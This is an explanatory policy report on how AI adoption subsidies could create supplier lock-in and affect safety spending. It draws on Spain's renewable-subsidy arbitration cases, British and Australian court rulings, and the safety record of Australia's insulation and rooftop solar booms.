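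That last result arises partly because the developer in the model can choose only between a high fee and a low one. If it could set any fee and cared only about current income, it would raise the fee by half the subsidy. Developers and deployers would therefore probably share an AI subsidy, in proportions that nobody has yet measured.

### After the subsidy ends

The model's subsidy lasts for both periods, but the same formulas show what an unexpected withdrawal would do. Suppose the government stops paying after the first period and k is 0.10, a value at which the developer chooses Defend with or without the subsidy. The deployer still stays, because the subsidy doesn't affect the comparison between staying and switching. Its second-period profit is 20% lower than if the payments had continued, and it does 11% less adaptation. It is still slightly better off in that period than if it had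 never been subsidised, because it keeps the experience it gained.

In the model, the rival's low fee stops the developer from charging more later. Outside the model, dependence can be more expensive. Imagine a deployer that pays $40,000 a year for an AI service, of which the government refunds a quarter. A rival offers an equally good service for $32,000 a year, but switching would take $25,000 worth of staff time. If the subsidy ends when the deployer needs the service for three more years, its yearly cost rises from $30,000 to $40,000. Switching would save $24,000 in fees, which is less than the staff time is worth, so the deployer stays.

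Withdrawing a subsidy can also make it worthwhile for a firm to leave its supplier. If the same deployer needed the service for four years, switching would save it $24,000 with the subsidy, which is too little to justify the change, but $32,000 without it, which is enough. The subsidy refunded part of every bill, so it reduced the savings from moving to the cheaper supplier.

### How strong is the tie to one AI model?

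Switching AI models can be expensive even when the computing is cheap. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a project in which adapting a small AI model took about $3 of computing but a lot of engineering effort. It also cites research showing that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can alter which AI model performs best, so a deployer can't assume that its old instructions will suit a new model. A firm may also lose customers while it switches. In the economic model in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology* (Pérez and Ponce, 2013), a competitor can win the buyers that a firm needs in order to learn a new technology, so firms sometimes reject better technologies in favour of ones that pay off sooner.

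However, AI models from different developers have become more alike. When Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out in July 2026, independent tests placed it close to leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Experience with one model may also carry over to another. In the two-period model's example, allowing for this eliminates the Dominate strategy once k for the rival's model passes about 0.018, while k for the developer's own model can be as high as 0.267. The subsidy has its harmful effect only when the developer would otherwise choose Dominate, so that effect would probably disappear too.

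Falling prices can make a deployer less likely to switch, though they also make staying cheaper. If both services in the example above halved in price, switching would save $4,000 a year instead of $8,000, and recovering the $25,000 would take more than six years instead of just over three. Lock-in would weaken only if the cost of switching fell too, for example because AI systems did more of the rewriting and testing.

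Lock-in to an AI supplier is therefore probably weaker and shorter-lived than lock-in to a reactor design. It is likely strongest for deployers that have built a lot around one model and weakest for those that use a model for standard tasks.

### Whether lock-in helps or harms safety

Staying with one AI model can make a deployer safer. Its staff learn how the model tends to fail, and tests written for it remain useful for longer. That makes it easier to justify safety work that takes years to pay for itself.

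But lock-in also makes firms less likely to switch to a safer model. The deployer in the example would pay $25,000 to switch to an equally priced but safer model only if it expected to avoid more than $25,000 in losses from errors. It would count only the errors it pays for, not the harm to customers who never complain. The developer has less reason to make its model safer if its customers are unlikely to leave, much as solar manufacturers saw little need for research when every panel sold. If a subsidy leads many firms to adopt the same model, they are also exposed to the same faults.

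Safety work can cause lock-in. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that investment in guardrails, the filters and limits placed on an AI model, can make switching more expensive. A deployer that invests more in guardrails may therefore depend more on its supplier. When the subsidy ends, the deployer can't easily reduce the supplier's bill, but it can reduce the hours that employees spend checking the system's answers. If the $10,000 a year in the example came out of a $15,000 budget for checks, the deployer would keep the same AI model with a third of the budget for checking it.

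A subsidy could limit this problem by paying for safety work that the deployer can reuse with any supplier, such as a set of test cases with known correct answers. A clinic with 500 past letters marked by its doctors can use them to test both its current AI model and a replacement. Reusing the tests would make switching less expensive, although the clinic would still have to adjust its filters and retrain its staff.

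## Court judgments and arbitration awards after subsidy cuts

Investors who lose a promised subsidy can ask a court or an arbitration tribunal for compensation. If they could rely on getting compensation, governments would gain little by breaking their promises, and firms would have less reason to fear retroactive changes. Spain is the best test of whether they can. Foreign investors have brought more than 50 claims, worth over €10 billion in total, over its cuts to renewable energy support between 2010 and 2014, according to Chambers' legal guide *Investor–State Arbitration 2025*.

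### What a state owes to investors

Under the legal idea of legitimate expectations, a state may owe something to those who relied on its specific assurances. A household with a signed 20-year tariff contract has an obvious complaint if the state stops paying after five years. The household's case is weaker if it relied instead on a law that parliament can amend, and weaker still if it relied on a minister's speech.

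Investment treaties usually require states to give foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", and tribunals have often taken this to cover expectations that the state created. The Energy Charter Treaty, in force since 1998, gives this protection to energy investors from one member country who invest in another.

The Spanish cases depend on what counts as an assurance. Under the 2007 decree, later tariff revisions would not affect plants already running, and investors read this as a promise. Spain argued that the underlying law guaranteed only a reasonable return, and that nobody could expect the rules to stay unchanged for the life of a solar plant. Tribunals have mostly accepted that a state may adjust its rules, but have held it liable when the change was drastic enough to undermine the investment.

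Whether a tribunal found Spain's cuts too drastic depended partly on which cuts it considered. In Charanne, decided in January 2016, a Dutch investor challenged only the 2010 changes. The tribunal rejected the claim because it found these changes were not severe enough and held that investors must expect the rules to change somewhat. In Antin, decided in 2018, investors in solar thermal plants challenged the 2013 and 2014 reforms, which replaced the tariff, and the tribunal ruled in their favour. In 2019 the NextEra tribunal awarded €290.6 million after finding that statements by the Spanish authorities had given the investor good reason to expect that the rules would keep its plants viable.

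### From filing to award

Before bringing a claim under the treaty, an investor must try to settle with the government for three months. It can then choose among several sets of arbitration rules. Most investors in the Spanish cases chose the rules of ICSID, a World Bank body for investment disputes, and others went to an arbitration institute in Stockholm. Each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides.

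The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty and how much it owes. To set the amount, it can compare the investment's value with and without the breach. For example, a plant might have earned €10 million a year for 20 years under the old rules but only €7 million under the new ones. At an interest rate of 8%, the lost €3 million a year is worth about €29.5 million today. If the tribunal thinks the state could fairly have cut the plant's income to €9 million, the investor is compensated only for the other €2 million a year, or about €19.6 million.

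The losing side can ask a committee of three to annul an ICSID award on narrow grounds, such as a serious breach of procedure, but can't appeal the award on its merits. Swedish courts, which have to follow EU law, can set aside awards made in Stockholm. If the award survives but the state doesn't pay, the investor asks courts in other countries to treat the award as one of their own judgments, then looks for state property to seize.

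Eiser, a British infrastructure investor, and a Luxembourg company filed a claim against Spain in 2013 over three solar thermal plants. In May 2017 the tribunal found that Spain's reforms had destroyed almost all of the investment's value and awarded them €128 million. But the arbitrator the investors appointed had not disclosed a long working relationship with the consultants who valued their losses. In June 2020, more than six years after the claim was filed, an annulment committee threw out the whole award because of the arbitrator's apparent bias.

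The committee had not decided that Spain treated the investors fairly, so they could bring their claim again before a new tribunal. In October 2025 the divided tribunal found that Spain had breached the treaty and awarded them €262 million (Mealey's, *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission*, 2025). Spain's victory in 2020 therefore delayed the case by more than five years, and the second award was twice as large as the first. Spain can also ask a committee to annul the second award.

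### Why some investors won and others lost

Spain has lost 27 of 52 arbitration cases and is still challenging several of those losses, according to *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026). That record is worse than usual, since states worldwide win more of these disputes than investors do (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-Compliant State*, 2025). The table shows some of the renewable energy claims that investors filed from 2016 onwards, taken from *Spain*, a case list kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

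| Investor | Home country | Claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordoba Beheer | Netherlands | €6.9m | €6.8m |
| Biram | Germany, Britain | €69.0m | €47.3m |
| EDF | France | €52.8m | €29.6m |
| Mitsui | Japan | €199.0m | €31.5m |
| Portigon | Germany | €122.8m | Spain liable, but no damages |
| FREIF Eurowind | Britain | €99.4m | Spain won on the merits |
| European Solar Farms | Denmark | €45.1m | Spain won, as the tribunal had no jurisdiction |

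Investors who won often got much less than they asked for. In Portigon, a case brought by a bank that had financed three solar plants, the tribunal found a breach of the treaty but awarded nothing. A breach need not cause a loss, for example when a plant earns less but still repays its lender.

In other cases the tribunal decided that it had no power to hear the dispute. The best-known is Green Power, a claim by Danish companies that a Stockholm tribunal rejected in 2022. According to Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain* (2025), the tribunal applied Swedish arbitration law and therefore considered EU law. It concluded that Spain could not validly have offered arbitration to investors from other EU countries. Most tribunals have rejected this argument, reasoning that Spain consented to arbitration in an international treaty and that EU law can't undo that consent.

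Spanish investors could not use the treaty against their own government, so they went to national courts, which dismissed their claims in full in almost all cases (Silván and Manzanedo, 2025, in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*). Spain's Supreme Court held that the law had promised a reasonable return but not a particular tariff. Spanish law protects legal certainty, but it bans retroactive rules mainly when they punish people or restrict individual rights.

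Two owners of identical neighbouring plants could lose the same income, and only the foreign one would get an award. A company's place of registration can matter more than where its money comes from. In NextEra, the claimants were Dutch companies owned by an American one.

### Why most of the awards remain unpaid

Investors from other EU countries who won awards still could not count on being paid, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against this kind of arbitration. Its Achmea judgment of 2018 held that investment treaties between member states can't send disputes to private tribunals, since these tribunals may have to interpret EU law but, unlike national courts, can't ask the Court of Justice for a ruling. The Komstroy judgment of 2021 extended this to the Energy Charter Treaty, and a 2022 ruling held that courts in member states can't enforce such awards.

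EU rules on state aid create another obstacle. A member state must notify the European Commission of a subsidy and get its approval before paying. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025) describes how Spain never notified its 2007 scheme, although an EU directive had restated this duty. The Commission treats compensation for losing unauthorised aid as aid itself, so in March 2025 it ordered Spain not to pay the €101 million owed to Antin, whether to Antin or to anyone who had bought the claim.

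Spain's failure to notify the scheme in 2007 thus became a reason not to pay its creditors 18 years later. The Commission's position has some logic, because any government could otherwise avoid the state aid rules by losing a case and paying the illegal subsidy as damages. But the investors had relied on a published decree, and the government was responsible for notifying the scheme.

Investors from outside the EU don't face this obstacle. For the same plant, a Spanish owner would probably have lost in court, a Dutch owner might have won an award that Spain was forbidden to pay, and a Japanese owner could have been paid in full, as the engineering company JGC was. A tribunal awarded JGC €23.5 million in 2021, and Spain paid it €32 million including interest in June 2025, after the Commission confirmed that the payment was not illegal aid. This was the first award over its renewable energy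 cuts that Spain had paid in full.

#### Courts outside the EU

Investors from EU countries have taken their awards to courts outside the EU. *Non-EU Courts on the Enforcement of Spain's Intra-EU Arbitration Awards*, a survey by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, describes courts in several countries reaching similar results for different reasons. Switzerland's highest court found nothing in the treaty that excluded disputes within the EU. An Australian court held that EU law takes precedence only inside the EU. In August 2025, it upheld four awards against Spain worth €469 million before interest.

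Spain also argued that foreign courts can't judge a sovereign state. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in March 2026, in the Antin investors' case. The court's own summary of the case, *Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg* (2026), explains that countries that join the ICSID Convention agree to let each other's courts recognise and enforce its awards. However, the convention preserves their immunity from execution (the seizure of their property), so an investor can hold a valid British judgment against Spain and still be unable to seize the money in a Spanish embassy's bank account.

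In August 2024, a US federal appeals court ruled that American courts have jurisdiction over the awards. The US government later told the Supreme Court that the ruling misapplied the law on state immunity, but advised against review because the issues were unlikely to change the outcome, according to Mealey's *United States Says High Court Need Not Review Intra-EU Arbitration Against Spain* (2026). The Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal on 29 June 2026 (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Spain’s Petition For Review Of Intra-EU Arbitration Cases*, 2026). By October, American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026).

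#### The search for assets

To collect from a state, creditors have to find property it uses commercially or money that others owe it. JGC's payment came from air traffic fees that creditors had frozen in Belgium. By August 2026, creditors had listed 400 Spanish assets they might seize (Morcillo, 2026, *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar*). The same month, a US ruling opened the way to seizing €135 million (Balseiro, 2026, *Estados Unidos abre la puerta a incautar 135 millones de euros*).

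Some of these attempts have failed. Spain's national football team avoided seizure in June 2026 after an American court found that the football federation runs its own budget (Economía Digital's *Guerra judicial por las renovables* (2026)). In October Spain won a case against the investment fund Blasket in a Belgian court and recovered €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

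Blasket buys awards from investors who would rather have some money now than wait for the full amount. The price depends on how easily the buyer can collect. In November 2025 an English court ruled that an investor can't transfer its rights under an ICSID award to another company, though the decision was still open to appeal. If other courts agree, investors will have to pursue Spain themselves, and their awards will sell for less.

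#### How much Spain owes

El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026) gives the most useful recent total, 27 unpaid awards worth €1.75 billion. In May 2026, Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) put the figure above €2.3 billion, but this includes interest and legal costs. Adding up the court judgments would count some awards more than once, because creditors take the same award to courts in several countries. For example, the €291 million that a Singapore court confirmed in October is almost certainly the NextEra award that had already been upheld in Australia.

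Even €2.3 billion is less than half of the €4.9 billion Spain spent on renewable energy support in 2011 alone. The cuts have therefore probably saved far more than the awards would cost, and Spain has paid little of the awards so far. This comparison leaves out legal fees and any higher returns investors have demanded since, but it suggests that arbitration only weakly deters a government in a budget crisis, which can save money immediately and argue about compensation for the next 15 years.

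#### Leaving the treaty

Several governments have responded by leaving the Energy Charter Treaty. Italy withdrew in 2015, France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and Spain followed on 17 April 2025. A sunset clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves, so foreign investors who built in Spain before it left can in principle bring claims until 2045. The EU and 26 of its member states have agreed that the clause does not apply between them. Tribunals may disagree, since the treaty has no such exception.

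The governments and the EU left the treaty partly for reasons unconnected with subsidy cuts, arguing that it protected fossil fuel investments at the expense of climate policy. Leaving it also removes one way for a government to make a promise believable. A Japanese company that built a solar plant in Spain in 2010 can threaten Spain with arbitration, but one that builds a plant there in 2027 will need some other treaty to do the same.

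### Rulings in Britain and Australia

British solar companies had more success in their national courts than Spanish ones, because the British government had exceeded its legal powers. In 2011 it planned to move systems completed from 12 December onto the lower tariff the following April. A household that finished in January 2012 would have earned the old rate for a few months and then about half as much. The environmental group Friends of the Earth and two solar companies sued. In January 2012 the Court of Appeal ruled that Parliament had given ministers no power to reduce the rate for a system that had already qualified.

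The government had to wait until March to apply the cut. For a household that had finished its installation between the original cut-off and March, the ruling could be worth about £750 a year for 25 years. The court did not say that the old tariff was good policy or that the government had to keep it open. The government might have won under a more flexible law.

A group of solar companies then claimed compensation for contracts they lost when the announcement frightened off customers. In *Breyer Group v Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that signed contracts could count as possessions under the European Convention on Human Rights, but that business the companies only hoped to win could not. So even a proposal that never takes effect can expose a government to claims, at least from firms with signed orders.

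Firms that relied on broader statements of policy did worse. In 2014 the High Court rejected solar developers' challenge to the government's decision to close another subsidy to large solar farms two years early. Ministers had indicated that the scheme would stay open until 2017, but the judge found no promise clear enough to bind them.

An Australian home insulation programme is a closer parallel to a short-lived AI incentive. In 2009 the federal government began paying for ceiling insulation in homes as an economic stimulus, and in 2010 it closed the programme early after four installers died. Insulation businesses that had bought stock and expanded to meet the demand brought a class action, *Roo Roofing v Commonwealth*, in the Supreme Court of Victoria. They argued that officials had designed and run the programme so carelessly that it had to end early.

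The court ruled against the businesses in May 2019. Costello, Stevenson and Menzies explain in *No duty owed by government to prevent financial loss to business* that the court treated the design and running of the programme as core policy decisions, which judges can't review for negligence. The businesses argued that they were challenging the daily work of officials, not the decision to launch the programme. But the court found that a stimulus was meant to be fast, and that the government would not have launched a programme as slow and regulated as the businesses said it should have been.

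The court also held that the businesses were not at the government's mercy, because they had freely joined a programme that was always temporary and could have limited their investment to allow for its end. This reasoning would probably apply to a consultancy that hires staff to install subsidised AI systems. A government that rushed out an AI subsidy with few safeguards, then stopped it after an accident, might owe such a company nothing. However, the ruling comes from one state court, and the programme had no statute of its own. Firms might have more success if a law set out who was entitled to payment, as one did in the British tariff case.

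In both countries, the government took little legal risk by ending support for newcomers. Courts may therefore push governments away from retroactive changes and towards closing schemes to newcomers suddenly.

### What an AI firm could claim

Most AI incentives are tax relief, which gives recipients relatively weak rights. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), for example, the executor of an estate bought shares and sold them at a loss two days later, purely to qualify for a new tax deduction worth about $2.5 million. A year later Congress narrowed the deduction and backdated the change, so the estate lost both the deduction and the money it had spent to get it. The US Supreme Court upheld the change because Congress had acted promptly to correct an expensive mistake and taxpayers have no right to an unchanging tax code.

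A legislature could thus repeal an AI deduction that proved unexpectedly expensive, and perhaps take back recent tax savings. Repealing it only for future spending would be safest, because firms would keep what they had already claimed. Backdating the repeal by many years would be harder to defend. If Singapore ended its 400% deduction a year early, a firm could complain that it had planned its spending around a published schedule, but the firm would have to show why that schedule bound the legislature.

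A data centre operator may be in a stronger position if the state has certified it for a tax exemption over a fixed period. The US Constitution restricts states from undermining their own contracts, but courts generally assume that a statute is a policy that a later legislature may change, unless its wording clearly creates a contract. An operator that signed an agreement to invest $500 million in return for ten years of tax relief would have a better claim than one that merely met the conditions in a tax law. The agreement's terms would matter, especially any clause that let the state change them.

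Grants commonly include clauses that let the funder end the funding early. US federal rules, for example, let an agency include a term allowing it to end a grant that no longer serves the agency's priorities. A recipient that has accepted this term will struggle to argue that it expected the money to continue. It may still have a claim for work it has already done, or a claim that the agency ignored its own procedures.

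Foreign owners might also bring a claim under an investment treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty covers energy, so it would not normally protect a data centre, but many treaties between two countries cover investment in general. Spain has about 60 such treaties in force, according to Chambers. Some include an umbrella clause, which lets an investor treat a breach of contract as a breach of the treaty.

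The loss of a tax incentive can be harder to challenge, because many treaties exclude tax measures from the promise of fair and equitable treatment. For this reason, the Eiser tribunal declined to rule on Spain's 7% levy on power plants. A foreign company that lost a sales tax exemption on its servers could face the same objection, even if it would have won a claim over the loss of an equally large cash grant.

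Arbitration is also far too expensive for a small deployer. Cordoba Beheer's €6.9 million claim is among the smallest against Spain, while a Singapore firm would lose at most S$25,500 a year if its enhanced deduction became an ordinary one. Most deployers are domestic firms anyway and have no treaty to rely on.

In the EU, it also matters whether the incentive needed the Commission's approval. EU judges have long held that a business normally can't have legitimate expectations about state aid that the Commission never approved, and the Commission can order the firm to pay it back. Grants of up to €300,000 per firm over three years are exempt, which probably covers many AI adoption schemes, but support for large data centres is more likely to need approval.

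It is unclear whether any firm had sued over a withdrawn AI incentive by late 2026. The American repeals are recent, and a state that ends its exemption only for new data centres gives existing operators little to sue over. Any claim about how courts would treat AI incentives is therefore inferred from cases about other subsidies.

The form of an incentive could affect safety spending even if nobody goes to court. Suppose a clinic receives a grant for an AI system and signs a one-year, $30,000 contract for independent testing that it can't cancel. If the agency ends the grant after six months, US federal grant rules may let the clinic recover the $15,000 it still owes the testers. If the clinic had instead relied on a tax deduction for future spending, and the legislature repealed it, the clinic would have to pay the $15,000 itself. A government could reduce the risk further by stating in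 the grant that it will cover testing and monitoring costs that the recipient can't cancel. The clinic would then have less reason to postpone safety work until it was sure the money would last.

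## Safety and workmanship in programmes that grew fast and stopped suddenly

Australia has unusually good records of workmanship from two subsidised booms, home insulation and rooftop solar, because government inspectors checked thousands of homes. The insulation programme, which the government ended abruptly, is the clearest case of an adoption subsidy that led to serious harm.

### Australia's Home Insulation Program

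The programme behind the *Roo Roofing* case began in February 2009, during the global financial crisis. The government offered up to A$1,600 per home to save energy and create jobs for less skilled workers. The main phase began in July 2009 and was due to last two and a half years, but the government closed the programme on 19 February 2010. By then, four young installers had died, three from electric shocks and one from heat exhaustion. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* reports 224 house fires under the programme.

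*The Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017), a teaching case that draws on evidence to a later royal commission, describes how two officials had one holiday weekend to design and cost the programme and were told not to consult the industry. They proposed a five-year, region-by-region rollout through large companies that would train their workers and sign contracts covering safety. The Australian National Audit Office found that the government rejected the five-year timetable because it would not stimulate the economy fast enough. On 31 March 2009, officials in charge of speeding up the stimulus replaced the regional companies with a system in which households hired installers themselves.

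From July the government also paid installers directly instead of reimbursing householders. Most householders paid nothing, so they had little reason to question the work, and few could inspect their own ceiling space. The environment department had nevertheless relied on them to check the quality of the work.

Before the programme, about 200 firms insulated roughly 70,000 existing homes a year. In the main phase, the government made 1.16 million payments for work done in less than eight months, or about 35,000 a week. The industry was doing as much every two weeks as it had done in a year. More than 10,800 firms registered to take part.

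Many of the new workers had no experience. At first, only supervisors needed a trade qualification, industry experience or insulation training. Other installers needed only a general construction safety card, which they could get online in about an hour. The department did not extend the competency rules to all installers until February 2010, the month the programme closed. The department had introduced few of its checks before mid-August 2009, and its staffing did not reach the planned level until December.

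#### Warnings about foil and fire

The most serious early warning was about foil insulation, which installers staple to roof timbers. Foil conducts electricity, so a staple that pierces a live cable can electrify the whole sheet. Three people in New Zealand had died this way in 2007 while fitting foil under their own floors. Peter Ruz, who represented insulation manufacturers, raised these deaths at a meeting with officials in February 2009 and emailed them about the danger the next day.

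Kevin Keeffe, the official managing the programme, later said he had thought New Zealand was different because the people who died there were untrained householders, whereas Australia would use trained and supervised workers hired through licensed brokers. But the government dropped the brokers within weeks and did not make its new training course compulsory. It kept paying for foil until early February 2010.

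Fires had a different cause, since insulation can trap heat if it covers wiring, transformers or ceiling lights that need ventilation. In March 2009 an electrical contractors' association wrote to the environment minister that installers were already covering lights. In April state agencies warned that such a large programme would increase the risk of poor work by unskilled labour.

#### What inspectors found

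By March 2010 inspectors had checked 13,808 roofs and found deficiencies in about 29%, ranging from minor faults to serious safety problems. A separate inspection of 15,000 homes, described in an Australian Senate inquiry, found fire hazards in 7.6%. That figure may overstate the rate across the programme, because inspectors partly targeted firms with poor records.

The royal commission, led by the lawyer Ian Hanger, identified seven significant failings. *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014) reports that these included the tension between insulating homes and stimulating the economy, and that the department was ill-equipped for a programme of this size. Hanger concluded that no single error explained what went wrong, but that the deaths were preventable.

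### The defence of the programme

Defenders of the programme argue that the industry was badly regulated before the subsidy began. Only South Australia licensed insulation installers, and the main national standard was 17 years old and did not cover foil. Hanger also found the existing regulation inadequate, according to Crikey. Frank Brennan, in an article reproduced in Menadue's *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program* (2014), criticises the commission for neglecting the state governments' responsibility for workplace safety and building rules.

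This means others share the blame, but the federal government is still partly responsible. Weak rules do less damage when 200 firms insulate 70,000 homes a year than when thousands of newcomers insulate more than a million, and the states had warned about this.

The programme's defence also depends on the number of fires per home insulated. The 224 fires came from about 1.1 million homes, or roughly 20 per 100,000. At that rate, the 70,000 homes the industry normally insulated each year would have led to about 14 fires. If the industry caused more than that before the programme, the programme was safer per home, even though it had far more fires in total. Publicity complicates the comparison, since fire crews were probably more likely to link a fire to insulation once the programme was in the news.

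The government asked CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to compare fire rates before and during the programme. CSIRO found that 24% of the inspected homes did not meet building standards, but it stressed that a home could break a standard without being at risk of fire. Pattens' *Home insulation safety plan update* reports CSIRO's finding that the fire risk in programme homes had fallen to around 2.5 incidents per 100,000 homes. This fall doesn't show whether the risk in the first months was higher than normal, because faulty insulation may catch fire early and inspectors had repaired some homes.

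Four deaths among 1.1 million homes is one for every 275,000, and the industry would have taken about four years to insulate 275,000 homes before the programme. A few years without a death before 2009 would therefore not prove that the old industry was safer. There is stronger evidence against the programme's decisions than against its death rate. New Zealand had excluded foil from a similar scheme, and Australian officials knew about the deaths in New Zealand before their own programme was fully running.

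### What the closure added

In March 2009 the environment minister, Peter Garrett, assured manufacturers that the scheme would last its full term unless the money ran out, adding, "You can take my word for that". Greg Rashleigh, who owned an insulation business, told the royal commission that this persuaded him to invest in a new factory. Less than a year later the government closed the scheme.

Long-established firms suffered for faults that other firms had often caused. Hanger found that the closure devastated businesses that had existed before the programme, and recommended compensating them. According to Climate Control News' *Final update on home insulation disaster*, the government expected to finish discretionary payments by April 2016, more than six years after the closure. The court awarded nothing to the firms that sued in *Roo Roofing*.

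The weak checks that put installers in danger also made the closure more damaging for good firms. The department didn't use the information in installers' claims to identify risky firms, and only 0.7% of removals from its register were for breaking the programme's rules. By November 2009 the number of claims and faulty installations had overwhelmed the department. With reliable records, it might have suspended the worst installers and let competent ones carry on, but it had no such records, so stopping everybody was a reasonable way to prevent further deaths.

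After the closure, the government still expected to spend A$424 million on inspecting and repairing homes, about 29% of what it had paid for insulation in the main phase. Some of this would have been necessary even if the programme had continued. But firms that went out of business could no longer return to fix their own work, which probably left more of the repairs to the government.

### Rooftop solar in New South Wales

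In April 2011, a month after taking office, the new government of New South Wales suspended new applications to the state's generous feed-in tariff for rooftop solar. It also planned a one-third cut in the rate paid to households already generating power, although it had promised before the election to keep existing programmes.

The consumer group Choice warned that sudden changes of this kind create a boom-and-bust cycle in which "unscrupulous operators" put households at risk. *pv magazine Australia* reports that Choice had seen widespread problems with wiring. Choice did not compare the quality of work before and after the suspension, so it did not measure whether the sudden change caused these problems.

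That February, two months before the suspension, inspectors visited 55 homes in Port Macquarie after complaints and found faults at 16 of them, three serious (Eco-Business, *Electricians urge national audit amid fears of solar death trap*). The minister responsible concluded that about 5% of the state's 120,000 systems, or 6,000 homes, could have a serious fault. A sample of 55 is too small to support that estimate. Even if inspectors had picked the homes at random, three serious faults would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 15%, or roughly 1,400 to 18,000 homes.

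A larger audit in Sydney covered 658 homes:

| Result | Homes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major defects | 122 | 18.5% |
| Minor defects | 418 | 63.5% |
| No defects | 118 | 18% |

The major defects were mostly circuit breakers that installers had wired backwards. Opening one can make electricity arc across the gap and, in the worst case, start a fire. Most of the minor defects were wrong or missing labels. The state's premier, Barry O'Farrell, called the risk "relatively low" and knew of only two fuse-box fires in the state, according to Eco-Business' *Major defects found in Sydney solar panels, says O'Farrell*.

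O'Farrell blamed the defects on the previous government's scheme, which he said was too generous and had caused a rush to install. He had a political reason to blame it, since he was cutting it. A rush is still a plausible cause, but a single audit of one area can't separate its effect from that of poor training or unclear wiring rules.

### Inspection rates over time

Australia's federal government, which subsidises rooftop solar separately from the states, began inspecting systems nationwide in May 2011. In the first 387 inspections, inspectors rated 4% of systems unsafe and 20% substandard, according to pv magazine's *Australia* (2011). An electricians' association then described the 20% as dangerous, although the official "substandard" rating means that a system fails some requirements but poses no immediate danger.

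The Clean Energy Regulator's *Analysis of Small-scale Renewable Energy Scheme Inspection Data* covers 28,041 inspections. The table shows the share of systems rated unsafe or potentially unsafe, and the share with exposed live parts, by year of installation.

| Year installed | Unsafe or potentially unsafe | Exposed live parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.0% | 0.75% |
| 2011 | 4.0% | 0.21% |
| 2012 | 3.3% | 0.09% |
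| 2013 | 3.8% | 0.09% |
| 2014 | 5.5% | 0.28% |
| 2015 | 2.4% | 0.15% |
| 2016 | 1.9% | 0.07% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.17% |
| 2018 | 1.7% | 0.22% |

In the national figures, faster growth did not always come with worse work. Installers fitted 95,000 systems in 2010 and had already fitted 205,000 in 2011 by October. Yet the unsafe rate was lower for 2011, and the rate of exposed live parts, a clear sign of careless work, fell by more than two-thirds. Inspections began during 2011, which may have made installers more careful. A bad year in one state might also not show up in national figures.

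The 2014 peak in the unsafe rate had more to do with a safety rule than with a subsidy. From October 2012 a new standard required a rooftop switch that lets firefighters and electricians disconnect the panels. Installers got three months' notice instead of the usual six. Many fitted the switch badly, so rain got in and corroded it, and a corroded switch can overheat and catch fire. The regulator also points to faulty switches that manufacturers recalled in 2014. The unsafe rate dropped after an industry body improved its instructions and training in September 2015.

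A rushed safety measure can create a new hazard. Firefighters had asked for the switch to make their work safer, but switches of this type caused 54 of 100 solar fires that Queensland's fire service recorded between 2014 and 2018. The service cautions that its data are incomplete.

Later figures are harder to compare because the standards and checklists changed. The Clean Energy Regulator's *Inspections update No. 24* gives an unsafe rate of 0.4% for systems installed in 2024, but by then most new systems no longer needed the rooftop switch. The substandard rate rose to 25.8% for 2021 installations before falling to 18.6% for 2024.

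In a more recent boom, Australian installers fitted over 569,000 subsidised home batteries between July 2025 and September 2026, about 38,000 a month. The Clean Energy Regulator's *Solar battery inspection results report* describes 4,322 inspections, of which 0.86% found an unsafe installation and 59.72% a substandard one, mostly because of labelling problems. If the inspected homes are typical, about 4,900 installations are unsafe. That is a lot of homes, but a low rate for such a fast expansion. Unlike the insulation programme, this one accepts only approved products, and the regulator can bar installers who repeatedly do poor work. But no battery is more than 15 months old, and faults such as corrosion take time to appear.

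### Separating growth, deadlines and reversals

All four deaths among insulation installers happened before the government closed the programme, and inspectors found bad wiring in Port Macquarie before the state suspended its tariff. The reversals therefore caused neither the deaths nor the bad wiring. The insulation closure did cause financial damage, including to careful firms.

Most of the physical harm in the insulation programme seems to have come from rapid growth without adequate training or checks. Officials left out safeguards to meet the opening date of 1 July 2009. Installers were not rushing to finish before the subsidy ended, because they expected it to last until about the end of 2011.

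There is much less evidence that a closing date makes work worse. Official figures for Britain's 2015 solar rush show how many systems were installed but not how well, so they can't confirm the warning about workmanship. The figures for the rushes in China and the United States have the same gap.

A rush of solar installations overloaded inspectors in the Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra. They examined every new system, and about half failed the first time, according to ACT Hansard (2011), the record of the territory's parliamentary debates. Each failure required another visit. The inspections caught faults before the final connection, but the average wait rose from six weeks for inspections booked in May 2011 to ten weeks for those booked in June.

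### Installing AI before an incentive closes

AI deployers could face the same queue. Suppose a tax break requires an AI system to be in use by 31 December, and a clinic wants outside testers to check it first. If the clinic books in early October, when the wait is six weeks, it gets its results in mid-November and has six weeks to fix any problems. If it books in early November, when the wait has grown to ten weeks, it won't get its results until mid-January, so it must launch without them or lose the tax break.

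A government can avoid forcing this choice by counting a signed contract and a booked test as meeting the deadline. It could also hold back part of the payment until the system passes. On a A$20,000 grant, it might pay A$14,000 on purchase and A$6,000 if the system passes within six months. The clinic then has a reason to finish the test, and the tests don't all have to happen in December.

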